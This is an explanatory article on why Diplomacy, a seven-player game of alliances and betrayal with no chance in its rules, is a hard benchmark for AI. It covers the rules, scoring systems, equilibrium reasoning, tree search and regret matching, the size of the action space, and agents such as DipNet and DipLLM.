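# Diplomacy as a multi-agent benchmark: why a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal without chance is hard for AI

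## The rules of Diplomacy and the terms used to analyse it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, designed by Allan Calhamer in the 1950s and first sold in 1959. Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War and tries to capture a majority of the marked cities and regions on the map. There are no dice or cards. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, and between turns they talk, make deals and often break them. A single power is too weak to get far without a neighbour's help, yet only one power can win outright. Since 2019 several AI laboratories have used the game as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing programs, because players have to choose allies, coordinate with them and judge when to end an alliance, none of which chess or Go requires. Experiments are needed to determine how much each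 feature adds to the difficulty.

### The board and the year

The map has 75 provinces, 56 on land and 19 at sea. Thirty-four of the land provinces contain a supply centre, and a power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre it owns. Under the current official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the seven powers start with 22 of the centres between them. Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey own three each and Russia owns four, with one unit on every owned centre. The other 12 centres are neutral. In the rulebook's sample game, the players have taken all 12 by the end of the second year, and from then on a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power. Players draw lots for the powers before the first turn, which is the only element of chance in the rules.

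A game year has two turns, Spring and Fall, beginning with Spring 1901. In each turn the players negotiate (for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before later ones), write one order per unit, reveal the orders together and resolve them. Units that have lost their province then retreat. After the Fall turn comes a winter adjustment, when players adjust their number of units to match their number of centres. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that brought deep learning to the game, divides the year into five phases: Spring movement, Spring retreat, Fall movement, Fall retreat and Winter adjustment. Players may negotiate before the two movement phases but not before retreats or adjustments.

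A centre changes owner only if a foreign unit occupies it at the end of a Fall turn. In the sample game, a French army moves into Spain in Spring 1901 and on to Portugal in the Fall, so France gains Portugal and Spain stays neutral. A power with more centres than units may then build, but only in its original home centres that are empty and that it still owns. A power with fewer centres than units must disband the excess, choosing which units to remove.

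### Four orders and a fight over Burgundy

All units have equal strength, and no province can contain more than one. A unit can *hold* (stay put) or *move* to a neighbouring province. A fleet at sea can *convoy* an army from one coast to another, and a chain of fleets can carry an army a long way in one turn. The fleets can belong to different powers. In one of the rulebook's examples, two English fleets and a French one carry an English army from London to Tunis. If an enemy forces any fleet in the chain out of its province, and there is no other route, the army stays where it is.

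The fourth order, *support*, is central to the game. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds its strength to another unit's attack or defence. It can only give support in a province it could have moved to. Since every unit has a strength of one, an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports the attack.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show how orders interact. France has units in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy, which borders Paris, Marseilles and Munich, is empty. If France orders Paris to Burgundy while Munich holds, the French unit moves in. If Munich also moves to Burgundy, the two units are equally strong, so both stay where they started. Players call this a bounce, or a standoff. If France also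 orders Marseilles to support the move from Paris, it has two units against one, so the Paris unit enters Burgundy and the German move fails.

If Italy also orders Piedmont to Marseilles, it gains no ground, because one attacker cannot push out one defender. But an attack on a supporting unit *cuts* its support whether or not the attack succeeds, so France and Germany are again one against one and bounce. (The exception is an attack from the province at which the support is aimed, which cuts the support only if it drives the supporter out. A German army already in Burgundy could not have saved itself with an unsupported attack on Marseilles.) Germany needed Italy's help to keep France out of Burgundy, and France had to decide what to do with Marseilles before knowing what Italy would order.

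Any power can support any other power's unit, and the unit's owner can neither demand this help nor refuse it, even when it is unwelcome. In one rulebook example, Austria orders armies from Serbia and Vienna into Budapest, intending them to bounce so that two units cover three provinces. Russia supports the army from Serbia, which then enters Budapest with a strength of two and leaves Serbia empty. Support applies only to the exact move named in the order. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia, the support is void. Two players who want to help each other must therefore agree on the move beforehand, and neither can check the other's orders before the reveal.

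Players are not bound by anything they say in negotiation or by written agreements. In the rulebook's example of one unit blocking others, the Russian player falsely tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold, so the two German units behind it cannot move. Players call an attack on an ally, or a broken promise, a *stab*.

### Endings, press and scoring

A power that owns 18 of the 34 centres after a Fall turn wins outright, which players call a *solo*. The previous edition of the rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), allows only one other ending, a draw by agreement in which all survivors share equally. The 2023 edition also lets players set a limit on turns or hours, after which the largest power wins, with tied players sharing the victory. Draws are common. Carter (2026) writes in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, a report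 on a face-to-face game, that most games end in ties of two, three or four players. About 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in a draw. Once one power gets close to 18 centres, the others have good reason to stop fighting each other and block it.

*Press* is the players' word for messages. In a press game, players can write or talk to each other privately. In a public-press game, everyone sees every message. In a no-press game, players can't send messages, but they can still signal through their orders. Paquette and colleagues chose no-press so that their agent could learn the game's mechanics before anyone added the problem of natural language.

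A solo is worth 1 and scores the other players 0. For draws there are at least three scoring rules in use, and they disagree quite a lot. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common. *Draw-size scoring* gives each of *n* survivors 1/*n*. *Sum-of-squares scoring* squares each player's number of centres and divides by the total of all the squares. A third rule leaves out the squaring and pays in proportion to centres. teccles (2020), in *Scoring systems*, a post on the forum of the playing site webDiplomacy, argues for it. Suppose a game ends in a draw with three survivors:

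| Centres at the end | Equal shares | In proportion to centres | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33.3% | 41.2% | 48.5% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% |

The top right figure, for instance, is 14² / (14² + 12² + 8²), or 196/404.

The scoring rule changes what a sensible player wants. Under equal shares, the leader gains nothing from a fifteenth centre unless it helps them win a solo or eliminate another player. Eliminating the smallest survivor would raise the other two from a third each to a half. Under sum of squares, a player's score depends on every centre, including those that change hands between other players. If the leader takes one from the middle power, making the counts 15, 11 and 8, the smallest power's score drops from 15.8% to 15.6% even though it lost no centres. Proportional scoring leaves that player at 23.5%, and teccles counts this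 neutrality among its advantages.

Research papers use different scoring rules. Anthony and colleagues give 1 for a win and, if the game reaches a cut-off at about 80 game years, equal shares to the survivors. Gray and colleagues use sum of squares in their tests between programs, as does *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on an agent built from a language model. An agent's percentage in one paper is therefore not directly comparable with a percentage in another.

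### Terms from game theory

Gray and colleagues call all of one player's orders for a turn, one for each unit, an *action*. A *joint action* is the full set of orders from all the players. On most turns, there are far too many joint actions for a program to list. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action a player could take in a given position. A *mixed strategy* is a policy that spreads its probability over several actions so that opponents cannot predict the choice.

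Loeb's *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers* describes a naval standoff that shows why players need such strategies. Turkey is pushing into the Ionian Sea and threatens two centres, Naples and Tunis. Italy has one fleet nearby and can guard only one of them. If Italy guards Naples, Turkey should attack Tunis, but then Italy should guard Tunis, so Turkey should attack Naples, and the cycle repeats. Each of these answers is a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against a given set of policies for the other players. Anthony and colleagues point out that a best response can be arbitrarily bad against any other policies. For example, always guarding Naples works against a Turkey that always attacks Naples, but fails if Turkey notices and attacks Tunis instead.

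A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In the standoff it has to be mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random. If the two centres are worth the same, each side picks between them with equal probability. If Naples is worth twice as much, Italy guards it two times in three while Turkey attacks it only one time in three, and neither side can do better by changing its odds. Loeb's own program could not find mixed equilibria because it searched only fixed choices. It would go round the cycle until its search time ran out, then play its current choice.

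A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. By this definition Diplomacy is a seven-player zero-sum game, since the scores add up to 1 under each of the scoring rules above. The term can mislead because only the total across all seven players is fixed. France and Germany can both do better in the same year if Russia does worse.

Researchers usually get a policy from a neural network in one of two ways. The first is to train the network to predict human players' orders, which produces an *imitation policy* (Gray and colleagues call theirs a "blueprint"). DipNet, the imitation model of Paquette and colleagues, chose the human's order for 61.3% of units when given the human's orders for the earlier units in the sequence. It reproduced a power's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. Gray and colleagues trained theirs on 46,148 games to imitate only players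 with above-average ratings. They reasonably assumed that a model trained to imitate everyone would also learn weak players' mistakes.

The second way is *self-play*, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Paquette and colleagues had their imitation model play all seven powers at once and updated it about 20,000 times. Half of the reward came from centres gained or lost during the game, and half from the final result. A solo earned 34 points, while a draw divided 34 points in proportion to centres.

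To compare two agents, researchers mostly use a *one-versus-six test*, in which one copy of agent A plays one power, six copies of agent B play the rest, and A's score is averaged over many games. The seven scores in each game add up to 1, so identical agents average one seventh, or about 14.3%. If A averages clearly more than that, it is doing better than the agents it plays against. Anthony and colleagues choose the lone agent's country at random for each game, which matters because some countries are easier to win with than others. In the human games used by Paquette and colleagues, Turkey won 7.2% of games outright and Italy won 3.6%.

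Researchers usually run the test in both directions, because the first result does not determine the second. One DipNet won 28.9% of its games outright against six copies of Albert, previously the strongest program, while one Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. Anthony and colleagues use an idea from evolutionary biology to interpret the score as a sign of whether a newcomer could invade a population made up entirely of the other agent.

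A weakness of this design, which Loeb described in the 1990s, is that copies of one program may ally with each other even if nobody intended it. A program that assigns more trust to players who propose good moves will assign the most to its own copies, because they evaluate moves the same way. Banning messages prevents alliances from forming this way, but the six copies still have the same habits.

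### Origins and early programs

Calhamer wanted to make a board game about the balance of power. In *The Invention of Diplomacy*, he recalls a 1945 magazine article which argued that several great powers of equal strength keep the peace because the rest can unite against an aggressor. He also recalls games of Hearts, a card game that went best when everyone combined against the leader. He allowed lying partly because it was realistic and partly because enforcing alliances would have brought contract law into the game. He completed the game in 1954 and paid for the first 500 sets himself in 1959, after the major companies had turned it down. Avalon Hill's *Computer Diplomacy* of 1982 was mainly a referee. Loeb credits Diplomat, which Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann developed at the Hebrew University and presented in 1989, as the first serious attempt at a program that could play. *Diplomat, an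 Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* says the program could make proposals to other powers, evaluate theirs, and hide its goals or explain them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) reports that it "consistently played better than human players". That is hard to reconcile with the judgement of Anthony and colleagues a quarter of a century later that programs were still far weaker than people, even at the simpler no-press game. According to Diplomacy AI - Albert's *DAIDE*, a group of programmers began building a shared environment in January 2002 in which programs could compete, and the program Albert came out of that community. Nearly all of these programs used hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues later assembled 156,468 anonymised human games: 105,266 with press (though without the text of the messages), 33,279 without, 1,290 with public press and 16,633 on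 other maps. They used these games to train DipNet, a neural network that beat Albert.

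## What the absence of chance removes and what uncertainty remains

Paquette and colleagues begin their paper by calling Diplomacy "non-stochastic". This means that the present position and the players' orders fully determine the next position. Let *s* be the state of the game (the units, the owners of the centres and the season) and let *a* = (*a*₁, ..., *a*₇) be the joint action, with one entry per player. The next state is then

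*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

where *f* stands for the rules. This is how Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write it. In a game with dice, the same state and orders could lead to several next states, and the rules would only give the probability of each.

For the game to work without chance, every possible set of orders needs exactly one result. Calhamer (1975) points out in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that conflicts come out the same whichever one the players resolve first. A unit with an illegal order, or no order, stands still. Calhamer explains in *A Dozen Years of "Diplomacy"* that this rule is there to keep inattentive players from holding everyone up.

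The absence of chance helps a program because applying the rules once gives the exact result of any joint action. With dice, the program would have to evaluate every possible roll and weight the results by their probabilities.

### Chance, hidden information and other people's choices

A player can be unsure what the next position will be for three reasons. The rules may involve *chance*, such as a dice roll. The game may have *hidden information*, facts about the present position that some players know and others don't. Or there may be *strategic uncertainty*, where all the players see the whole position but don't know what the others are choosing at that moment. Poker has both chance and hidden information because its cards are shuffled and dealt face down. No-press Diplomacy has only strategic uncertainty. Press games add some hidden information, because England can't read the messages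 that France and Germany send each other.

The research literature uses different terms for the same uncertainty, which can be confusing. Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, study games with "simultaneous moves, but otherwise perfect information", while Gray and colleagues call Diplomacy an imperfect-information game. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, explain the link using rock-paper-scissors. One player writes down a choice and turns the paper face down, and the other then chooses without looking. This turns a game of simultaneous moves into a game of hidden information. In Diplomacy, the players reveal all their orders at the end of every turn, so nothing about the board stays secret for longer than that.

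Players can keep what they want secret for a whole game. Not all of them have the preferences that Rosen's *Diplomacy and Game Theory* assumes, which rank a win above a two-way draw, a two-way draw above a three-way draw, and so on down to elimination. Some would rather keep an alliance going to a shared draw than win alone (players call them "carebears"), and some hold grudges and would accept elimination to stop an attacker from winning. Pretending to be one of these people is often useful, so others tend not to believe those who really are. A player can therefore know the rules and the whole board and still predict the others badly.

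### Luck and blame

Paquette and colleagues argue that because Diplomacy has no dice, players "must put their faith in other players". In the earlier benchmarks they cite (poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and the video games Dota and StarCraft), they say players could also rely on chance to win.

A lack of chance can't make a game hard by itself, since chess and Go have no dice either and programs now play both far better than people do. Diplomacy players need allies because all units are equally strong and any power can support any other, and they would still need them if the rules added a dice roll to every battle. With only two players, that need disappears completely. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules and still has no dice. The agent reached superhuman level through self-play, without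 any human games.

The rules of Diplomacy leave nothing to chance, but players can still have what most people would call luck when they guess an opponent's orders. The *rec.games.diplomacy Frequently Asked Questions* says "Chance plays no part", which is correct about the rules. *The Tactics of Diplomacy*, an article for players, advises anyone who is outnumbered to guess the enemy's orders and play the best reply. The guess will probably be wrong, but a right one can do a lot of damage. *The Game of Diplomacy* describes a defensive line in which a Russian army in Warsaw can support Prussia or Livonia but not both, so attackers who guess correctly can break through.

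Other players' blunders are another kind of luck. Calhamer noticed this in Hearts, where someone who protects their own score instead of attacking the leader spoils the game for the rest. In *The Roots of Diplomacy*, he argues that negotiation solves the problem because the players who suffer from someone's bad move had a chance to talk them out of it, so their failure to persuade is part of the contest. This is a good answer for press games but not for no-press games, where nobody can talk.

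Without dice, players can assign blame more easily. In a dice game, an ally whose promised attack fails can blame the roll. In Diplomacy, all orders become public each turn, and War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, notes that players can then compare them with what was promised. If Germany promised to support a French move into Burgundy but ordered its army in Munich to hold, France can see this in the orders and rule out bad luck.

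There can still be innocent reasons. Germany may have written the order wrongly or misunderstood which move France wanted. Or a third power may have cut the support Germany ordered, which looks innocent, although in a press game Germany could have privately invited the attack. The Dispatch's *Military Intelligence* (1960) describes a game in which Calhamer's units all stood still because Turkey and Austria had apparently stolen his orders, which were at the bottom of a padlocked waste basket. An ally waiting for his help would have seen only that it didn't come.

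Calhamer advises making agreements that protect against "fools as well as dastards", and he thinks fools are sometimes more dangerous because they are harder to predict. He had also heard of a group in California that tried making alliances binding. They spent the whole game arguing about whether anyone had broken one, even though they could read every order.

### A guessing game

The standoff between an Italian and a Turkish fleet over Naples and Tunis shows how much uncertainty remains even when both sides can see the whole position. If both fleets move to the same centre, they bounce and Italy loses nothing, but if they move to different centres, Turkey takes one.

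The odds given earlier, for a Naples worth twice as much as Tunis, come from a short calculation. Let Naples be worth 2 and Tunis 1. (Naples is a home centre, so Italy can build units there.) Turkey's gain, which is also Italy's loss, is:

| | Italy guards Naples | Italy guards Tunis |
|---|---|---|
| **Turkey attacks Naples** | 0 | 2 |
| **Turkey attacks Tunis** | 1 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that Italy guards Naples. Attacking Naples then gains Turkey 2(1 − *q*) on average, and attacking Tunis gains it *q*. Turkey will choose whichever is larger, so Italy does best by making them equal:

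2(1 − *q*) = *q*, so *q* = 2/3

Either attack now gains Turkey 2/3 on average. Let *p* be the probability that Turkey attacks Naples. Italy loses 1 − *p* on average if it guards Naples and 2*p* if it guards Tunis. The two losses are equal when *p* = 1/3, and the average loss is again 2/3.

Turkey attacks Naples, the better target, less often because Italy usually guards it. If Turkey attacked Naples half the time, Italy could guard it every time and cut its average loss to 1/2.

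Suppose Turkey gets one more try after a bounce. A bounce is then worth 2/3 to Turkey, the value of the second try, so 2/3 replaces both zeros in the table. By the same algebra, Italy guards Naples four times in five, Turkey attacks it one time in five, and the value rises to 14/15. Working back from the last turn like this is called *backward induction*. Kovařík and Lisý mention that two-player games of this kind are also called "stacked matrix games", because each entry in one table can be the value of another table.

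Rosen analyzes a case from the opening in which France has moved its army from Marseilles to Spain and Italy has made a surprise move to Piedmont, next to Marseilles. France can go back to defend Marseilles or stay and gain Spain. Rosen assumes that France loses 5 if it stays and Italy attacks, 2 if it goes back and Italy doesn't attack, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, France goes back five times in seven and Italy attacks two times in seven, so France loses 10/7 on average. If France always went back and Italy expected this, France would lose 2. Rosen admits that the payoffs are arbitrary. The calculation also includes only France and Italy, which is reasonable for one turn just after a surprise attack but not for most of the game.

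Good players need random numbers even though the rules involve no chance. In *The Diplomacy Programming Project*, Loeb imagines two allies asking the person running the game to roll a die for them. The first ally gets a private signal on a 1 or 2, the second gets one on a 5 or 6, and neither does on a 3 or 4. This lets them randomise as a team without both getting the signal in the same turn, which could happen if they rolled separately.

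### Why ordinary tree search fails

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which had its first big success in Go, chooses moves by simulating many continuations of a game. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a tree of possible moves. At each step, the program favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. After each simulation, it updates the average score of every move along the way with the result. With enough simulations, the program spends most of them on the best moves.

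This suits games in which players take turns, because the player to move can see the opponent's last move and always has a move at least as good as any other. In the guessing game no single move is best, so the program has to find the right probability of playing each one.

One way around this is to treat the players as if they take turns. If Italy chooses first and Turkey sees the choice, Italy guards Naples and Turkey takes Tunis, for a value of 1. If Turkey chooses first, Italy blocks it and the value is 0. The true value, 2/3, is between the two. Bošanský and colleagues prove that the turn-based versions always give upper and lower limits on the true value in two-player zero-sum games, because moving second is at least as good as moving simultaneously. When the limits are equal, taking turns doesn't change the value. When they differ, it gives one player knowledge of the other's move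 that no real player has.

The other way is for the simulations to have both players choose at once and to keep separate averages for each player. Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, show how this goes wrong in a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. Each round divides 100 points. Rock beats scissors 100 to 0, paper beats rock 75 to 25, scissors beats paper 55 to 45, and a tie gives each player 50. In the only equilibrium, players choose rock 6.25% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 31.25%. The standard search can instead settle into a cycle in which both players use each move a third of the time.

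It gets stuck because the two simulated players' moves become correlated. Both average 50 points, the same as in equilibrium, so their scores give them no reason to change. A real opponent's moves won't be correlated with theirs. Always playing rock earns about 58 points against someone who picks each move a third of the time. In another run, the researchers gave the two players different bonuses for trying neglected moves, and after about a million simulations the first was choosing scissors 81% of the time. Always playing rock against that player earns 87.5 points.

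This is why *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls Monte Carlo tree search "unsound" for games like Diplomacy. The search isn't guaranteed to find the right odds, and an opponent who works out its habits can exploit them. It can still work well. Bošanský and colleagues note that CadiaPlayer, which used this kind of search, was the top-ranked player in general game-playing competitions for several years, even though some of the games had simultaneous moves.

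Researchers have also partly repaired it. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) proves that one form of tree search approaches an equilibrium if it chooses moves using a *Hannan consistent* rule, which does as well in the long run as the best single move would have done in hindsight. Kovařík and Lisý later built a counterexample showing that such a rule isn't enough for the standard form of the search. Their fix was to update each move with the average result of the joint action instead of the latest result. In their experiments, two common rules worked without the fix, and did so faster. They leave chance out only to simplify the notation, and their results hold with it too. But all of these proofs are for two-player zero-sum games, so they don't cover seven-player Diplomacy.

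### Solving one turn at a time

The Diplomacy agents of Gray and colleagues and of Bakhtin and colleagues treat the current turn as a small game, like the table for Naples and Tunis but with seven players, instead of using the tree. Each agent lists some plausible actions for each power, uses the rules to find the position that each joint action leads to, and estimates how good that position is for each power. It then looks for an equilibrium of this one-turn game and picks its own action at random, using the probabilities it has found.

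*Regret matching* is one method for finding the odds. The program plays the one-turn game against itself many times. After each round, it works out how much better or worse each action would have done than the program's current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's *regret*. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals.

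In the guessing game, both sides start at fifty-fifty. Suppose both choose Naples in the first round. Turkey would have gained 1 by attacking Tunis, while its fifty-fifty mix would have gained 1/2 on average, so its regret is +1/2 for Tunis and −1/2 for Naples. Turkey switches to Tunis. Italy's regret is +1 for guarding Naples and −1 for guarding Tunis, so it keeps guarding Naples. It then loses Tunis twice, which raises its regret for guarding Tunis to +1 as well, so it goes back to fifty-fifty. The odds keep swinging, but their average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium of 2/3 and 1/3. With more than two players, regret matching generally guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

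Gray and colleagues compared this equilibrium program with a simpler one that assumes the other six powers will follow the imitation policy and plays a best response to it. Against six copies of the imitation policy, where that assumption is correct, the best-response program scored 69.3% and the equilibrium program scored 52.7%. The equilibrium program did better when the two played each other. It scored 17.2% alone against six best-response programs, while a single best-response program scored 11.1% against six equilibrium programs. An agent equal to its opponents would score 14.3%.

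## How the map and the orders create a huge joint action space

The agents that solve one turn at a time look at only a short list of actions for each power. They can't look at every action because each extra unit multiplies the number of possible combinations of orders.

### Counting the orders

On the first turn, the French army in Paris has 11 possible orders, six of which are supports. It can hold, or it can move to Brest, Picardy, Burgundy or Gascony. It can support the French fleet in Brest in staying there or in moving to Picardy or Gascony. It can also support a move by the army in Marseilles to Burgundy or Gascony, or by the German army in Munich to Burgundy.

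Anthony and colleagues report an average of about 10 possible orders per unit on the first turn. A power with three units therefore has about 1,000 possible actions, and Russia, with four units, has about 10,000. Any action by one power can occur with any action by another, so the counts multiply across the seven powers. With 22 units on the board, this gives about 10^22 joint actions, or more exactly 10^22.3, which is about 2 × 10^22.

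The number grows during the game as players build more units, up to a maximum of 34 on the board, and as the units move closer together, which gives each more neighbours to support. Paquette and colleagues give an average of 26 possible orders per unit. Anthony and colleagues replayed 21,831 human no-press games and counted the legal actions for whole turns.

| | Units | Combinations of orders |
|---|---|---|
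| One power with three units, first turn | 3 | about 10^3 |
| All seven powers, first turn | 22 | 10^22.3 |
| One power at its largest, 26 orders per unit | 17 | about 10^24 |
| All seven powers, median movement turn | varies | 10^45.8 |
| All seven powers, largest movement turn | up to 34 | 10^64.3 |

Split evenly among seven powers, the median works out at about 3.5 million actions each.

A single power can have at most 17 units, because owning 18 centres ends the game. Paquette and colleagues write that one player may have up to 34, and *DipLLM* repeats the figure, but 34 is the limit for all the players together. With an average of 26 orders per unit, 34 units would give one player about 10^48 actions, while 17 units give about 10^24. Most powers have far fewer than 17 units, since seven players share 34 centres. A power with six units has about 300 million actions at the same average.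 A computer could list these, but it could hardly test each one against everything the other six powers might do.

The list of separate orders is short by comparison. Seventeen units with 26 possible orders each have only 442 orders in total, which easily fit into a language model's prompt. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lists every legal order in the prompt for general language models, but the models still gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time.

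### The size of the game tree

A *game tree* contains every possible course of play from the starting position. Anthony and colleagues made a separate estimate of its size from each human game by multiplying the number of joint actions available on each turn. A game with 4 options on the first turn, 2 on the second and 3 on the third would give an estimate of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The median estimate was 10^896.8. This fits the figures for single turns, since the median game has 20 movement turns, and 20 turns with 10^45.8 joint actions each would give 10^916.

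The estimate is a rough guide. Diplomacy has no turn limit and no rule against repeating a position, so the full tree is infinite. One game that lasted 157 movement turns produced an estimate of 10^7478. When the researchers cut long games off after 20 movement turns, the median fell to 10^867.8 and the maximum to 10^1006.7. But they also included games that players on some sites had cancelled by agreeing to a draw after a couple of turns, which makes their estimates too low.

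More importantly, many joint actions lead to the same position. For example, an army in Marseilles can support a move from Paris to Burgundy, but the support has no effect if the army in Paris doesn't move there, if nobody opposes the move, or if an attack on Marseilles cuts the support.

On the first turn, for example, the army in Paris has 11 possible orders but can end up in only five places. Twenty-two units like it would have 11^22, or about 10^22.9, joint actions but at most 5^22, or about 10^15.4, arrangements on the board (leaving out units that have to retreat). On average, more than ten million joint actions would lead to each arrangement.

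### Orders that only work together

The large number of actions in Diplomacy is a serious problem because the value of an order depends on the other orders. If a player could judge each unit's order separately, someone with 17 units could compare 26 orders for each unit, 442 in total, and combine the best ones.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how often orders interfere with each other in human no-press games. They worked out the next position as if every order had succeeded. This gave the right position 98.2% of the time in retreat and adjustment phases, but only 4.8% of the time in movement phases.

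Ni and colleagues also gave language models the orders of all seven players and asked for the next position, without providing the map. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol got the whole position right in 10.1% of movement phases. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, managed 30.8% after training on 20,000 examples and 87.7% after training on 320,000. Models can learn how orders interact, but they need a lot of examples. They also have trouble recognising changes that make no difference. When the researchers replaced one player's orders with others that led to the same position, GPT-6-Sol predicted a different position 83.3% of the time.

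An agent with the rules built in doesn't have this problem, but it still has to find orders that work together, and it seldom will by trying orders at random. Suppose it happens to order its army in Marseilles to support a move from Paris to Burgundy. The support helps only if the agent also orders that move and another power opposes it. Bakhtin and colleagues cite this as one reason the action space is hard to learn by trial and error.

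Convoys need even more coordination. In the rulebook's example, an English army travels from London to Tunis, which requires matching orders for the army and three fleets. If each of the four orders were picked at random from 26 options, all four would be right about once in 457,000 tries.

Bakhtin and colleagues show a position from the two-player game, France against Austria, in which France has a unit in Tyrolia. France's position would be strong, but Austria has exactly two actions, each a complete set of orders, that dislodge this unit. The chance of picking one of them at random is about one in a million, so a program that tries 10,000 random actions has about a 1% chance of finding either, and it would need nearly 700,000 tries for an even chance. It can't easily find them by gradual improvement either, because changing a single order in one of them will almost always make the attack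 fail. An action that is nearly right therefore looks no better than many others.

Predicting the other players' orders is also difficult because small errors add up. Ni and colleagues used DipNet, the imitation model, to predict the orders of an agent's six opponents. It got 45.9% of the individual orders right, which is good when a unit has about 26 options. But when they combined these predictions with the agent's real orders and applied the rules, the resulting position was entirely correct in only 0.1% of movement phases. An agent that plans for a single predicted joint action will therefore almost always plan for the wrong one.

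### Choosing orders unit by unit

DipNet avoids listing actions by choosing one order at a time. Suppose a player has *D* units, and let *o*₁ be the order for the first unit, *o*₂ the order for the second, and so on. The probability of the whole action *a* in state *s* is then

π(*a* | *s*) = π(*o*₁ | *s*) × π(*o*₂ | *s*, *o*₁) × ... × π(*o*_D | *s*, *o*₁, ..., *o*_D−1)

For a player with 17 units, a model can choose orders one unit at a time, making 17 choices from about 26 orders each instead of one choice from 10^24 actions. In principle, this method can still represent any probability distribution over whole actions, because the probability of each order can depend on the orders already chosen.

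DipNet first processes the map so that its description of each province includes information about the surrounding ones. It then chooses orders for the player's units one at a time, in a fixed sequence that runs roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right, so neighbouring units usually come close together. At each step, a network with a running memory of its earlier choices gives a probability to every order, and a filter removes the illegal ones. If the network has already ordered the unit in Paris to Burgundy, it can use that choice when selecting an order for the unit in Marseilles.

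Paquette and colleagues measured how well this coordination lasts over a long sequence. DipNet correctly predicted human players' support orders 40.3% of the time for the first unit and 32.2% for the sixteenth. A version that saw the board but not the previous turn's orders was almost as accurate for the first unit, at 38.5%, but fell to 25.9% for the sixteenth.

When a model chooses orders in sequence, an early mistake affects the later orders. DipNet's accuracy on single orders falls from 61.3% to 47.5% when it continues from its own earlier orders instead of the human player's. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a sensible plan that differs from the human's also counts as wrong.

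Rare orders are another difficulty. Gray and colleagues count over 13,000 different orders in the game, and many seldom occur in the training data. They therefore represented each order by its type and the provinces involved, so that what their network learned about common orders could help with rare ones. This raised the network's accuracy from 61.3% to 62.0%.

DipLLM, the agent built from a language model, also chooses orders one unit at a time. A program describes the board in text and prompts the model for one unit's order, then adds that order to the prompt before requesting the next. The researchers fine-tuned the model on games that DipNet had played, after using a search procedure to estimate the value of full sets of orders in those games.

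To train the model on single orders, they needed to know what an order is worth before the player has chosen the rest of the action. They define the value of the order for unit *d*, given the orders already chosen, as

*Q*_d = log Σ exp(*Q* + β log τ)

Here *Q* is the estimated value of a complete action, τ is the probability that an imitation policy would choose it, and β controls how closely the agent sticks to human-like play. The sum covers every way of ordering the remaining units, so an order gets a high value if it leaves good and reasonably human-like ways to complete the action. *DipLLM* includes a proof that choosing orders one by one with these values gives the same probabilities as choosing whole actions directly. The sum has too many terms to compute exactly, so the researchers approximate it from a sample of actions.

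They also tested how much each part of the method contributes. In this test, one agent played against six DipNets:

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All orders in one step | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning barely helped DipLLM when it had to produce all its orders at once. When it was fine-tuned to produce them one at a time, it scored twice what a player as strong as its opponents would.

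In no-press games among a mixed group of five agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the full game with messages, scored 20.8%. Neither agent used search during play. DipLLM needed only about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, although the researchers estimated Cicero's amount from the computing power it used. DipLLM's training data came from DipNet and the search procedure, so it depended on other programs to find good actions.

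### Comparing a small sample of actions

Choosing orders in sequence produces a plausible action but doesn't compare it with the alternatives. *Sampled Best Response*, a method from Anthony and colleagues, makes this comparison for a small sample. It uses a candidate policy to suggest actions for the player, a base policy to predict the opponents, and a value network *v* that estimates the player's expected score in a given position. In state *s*, it works as follows:

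1. Draw *B* sets of orders for the six opponents from the base policy, and call them *b*₁ to *b*_B.
2. Draw *C* actions for the player from the candidate policy.
3. Combine each candidate *c* with every set of opponents' orders, use the rules *f* to find the next positions, and average their values: *Q*(*c*) = (1/*B*) Σ *v*(*f*(*s*, (*c*, *b*_k)))
4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

This takes *B* × *C* evaluations, however many actions the player has.

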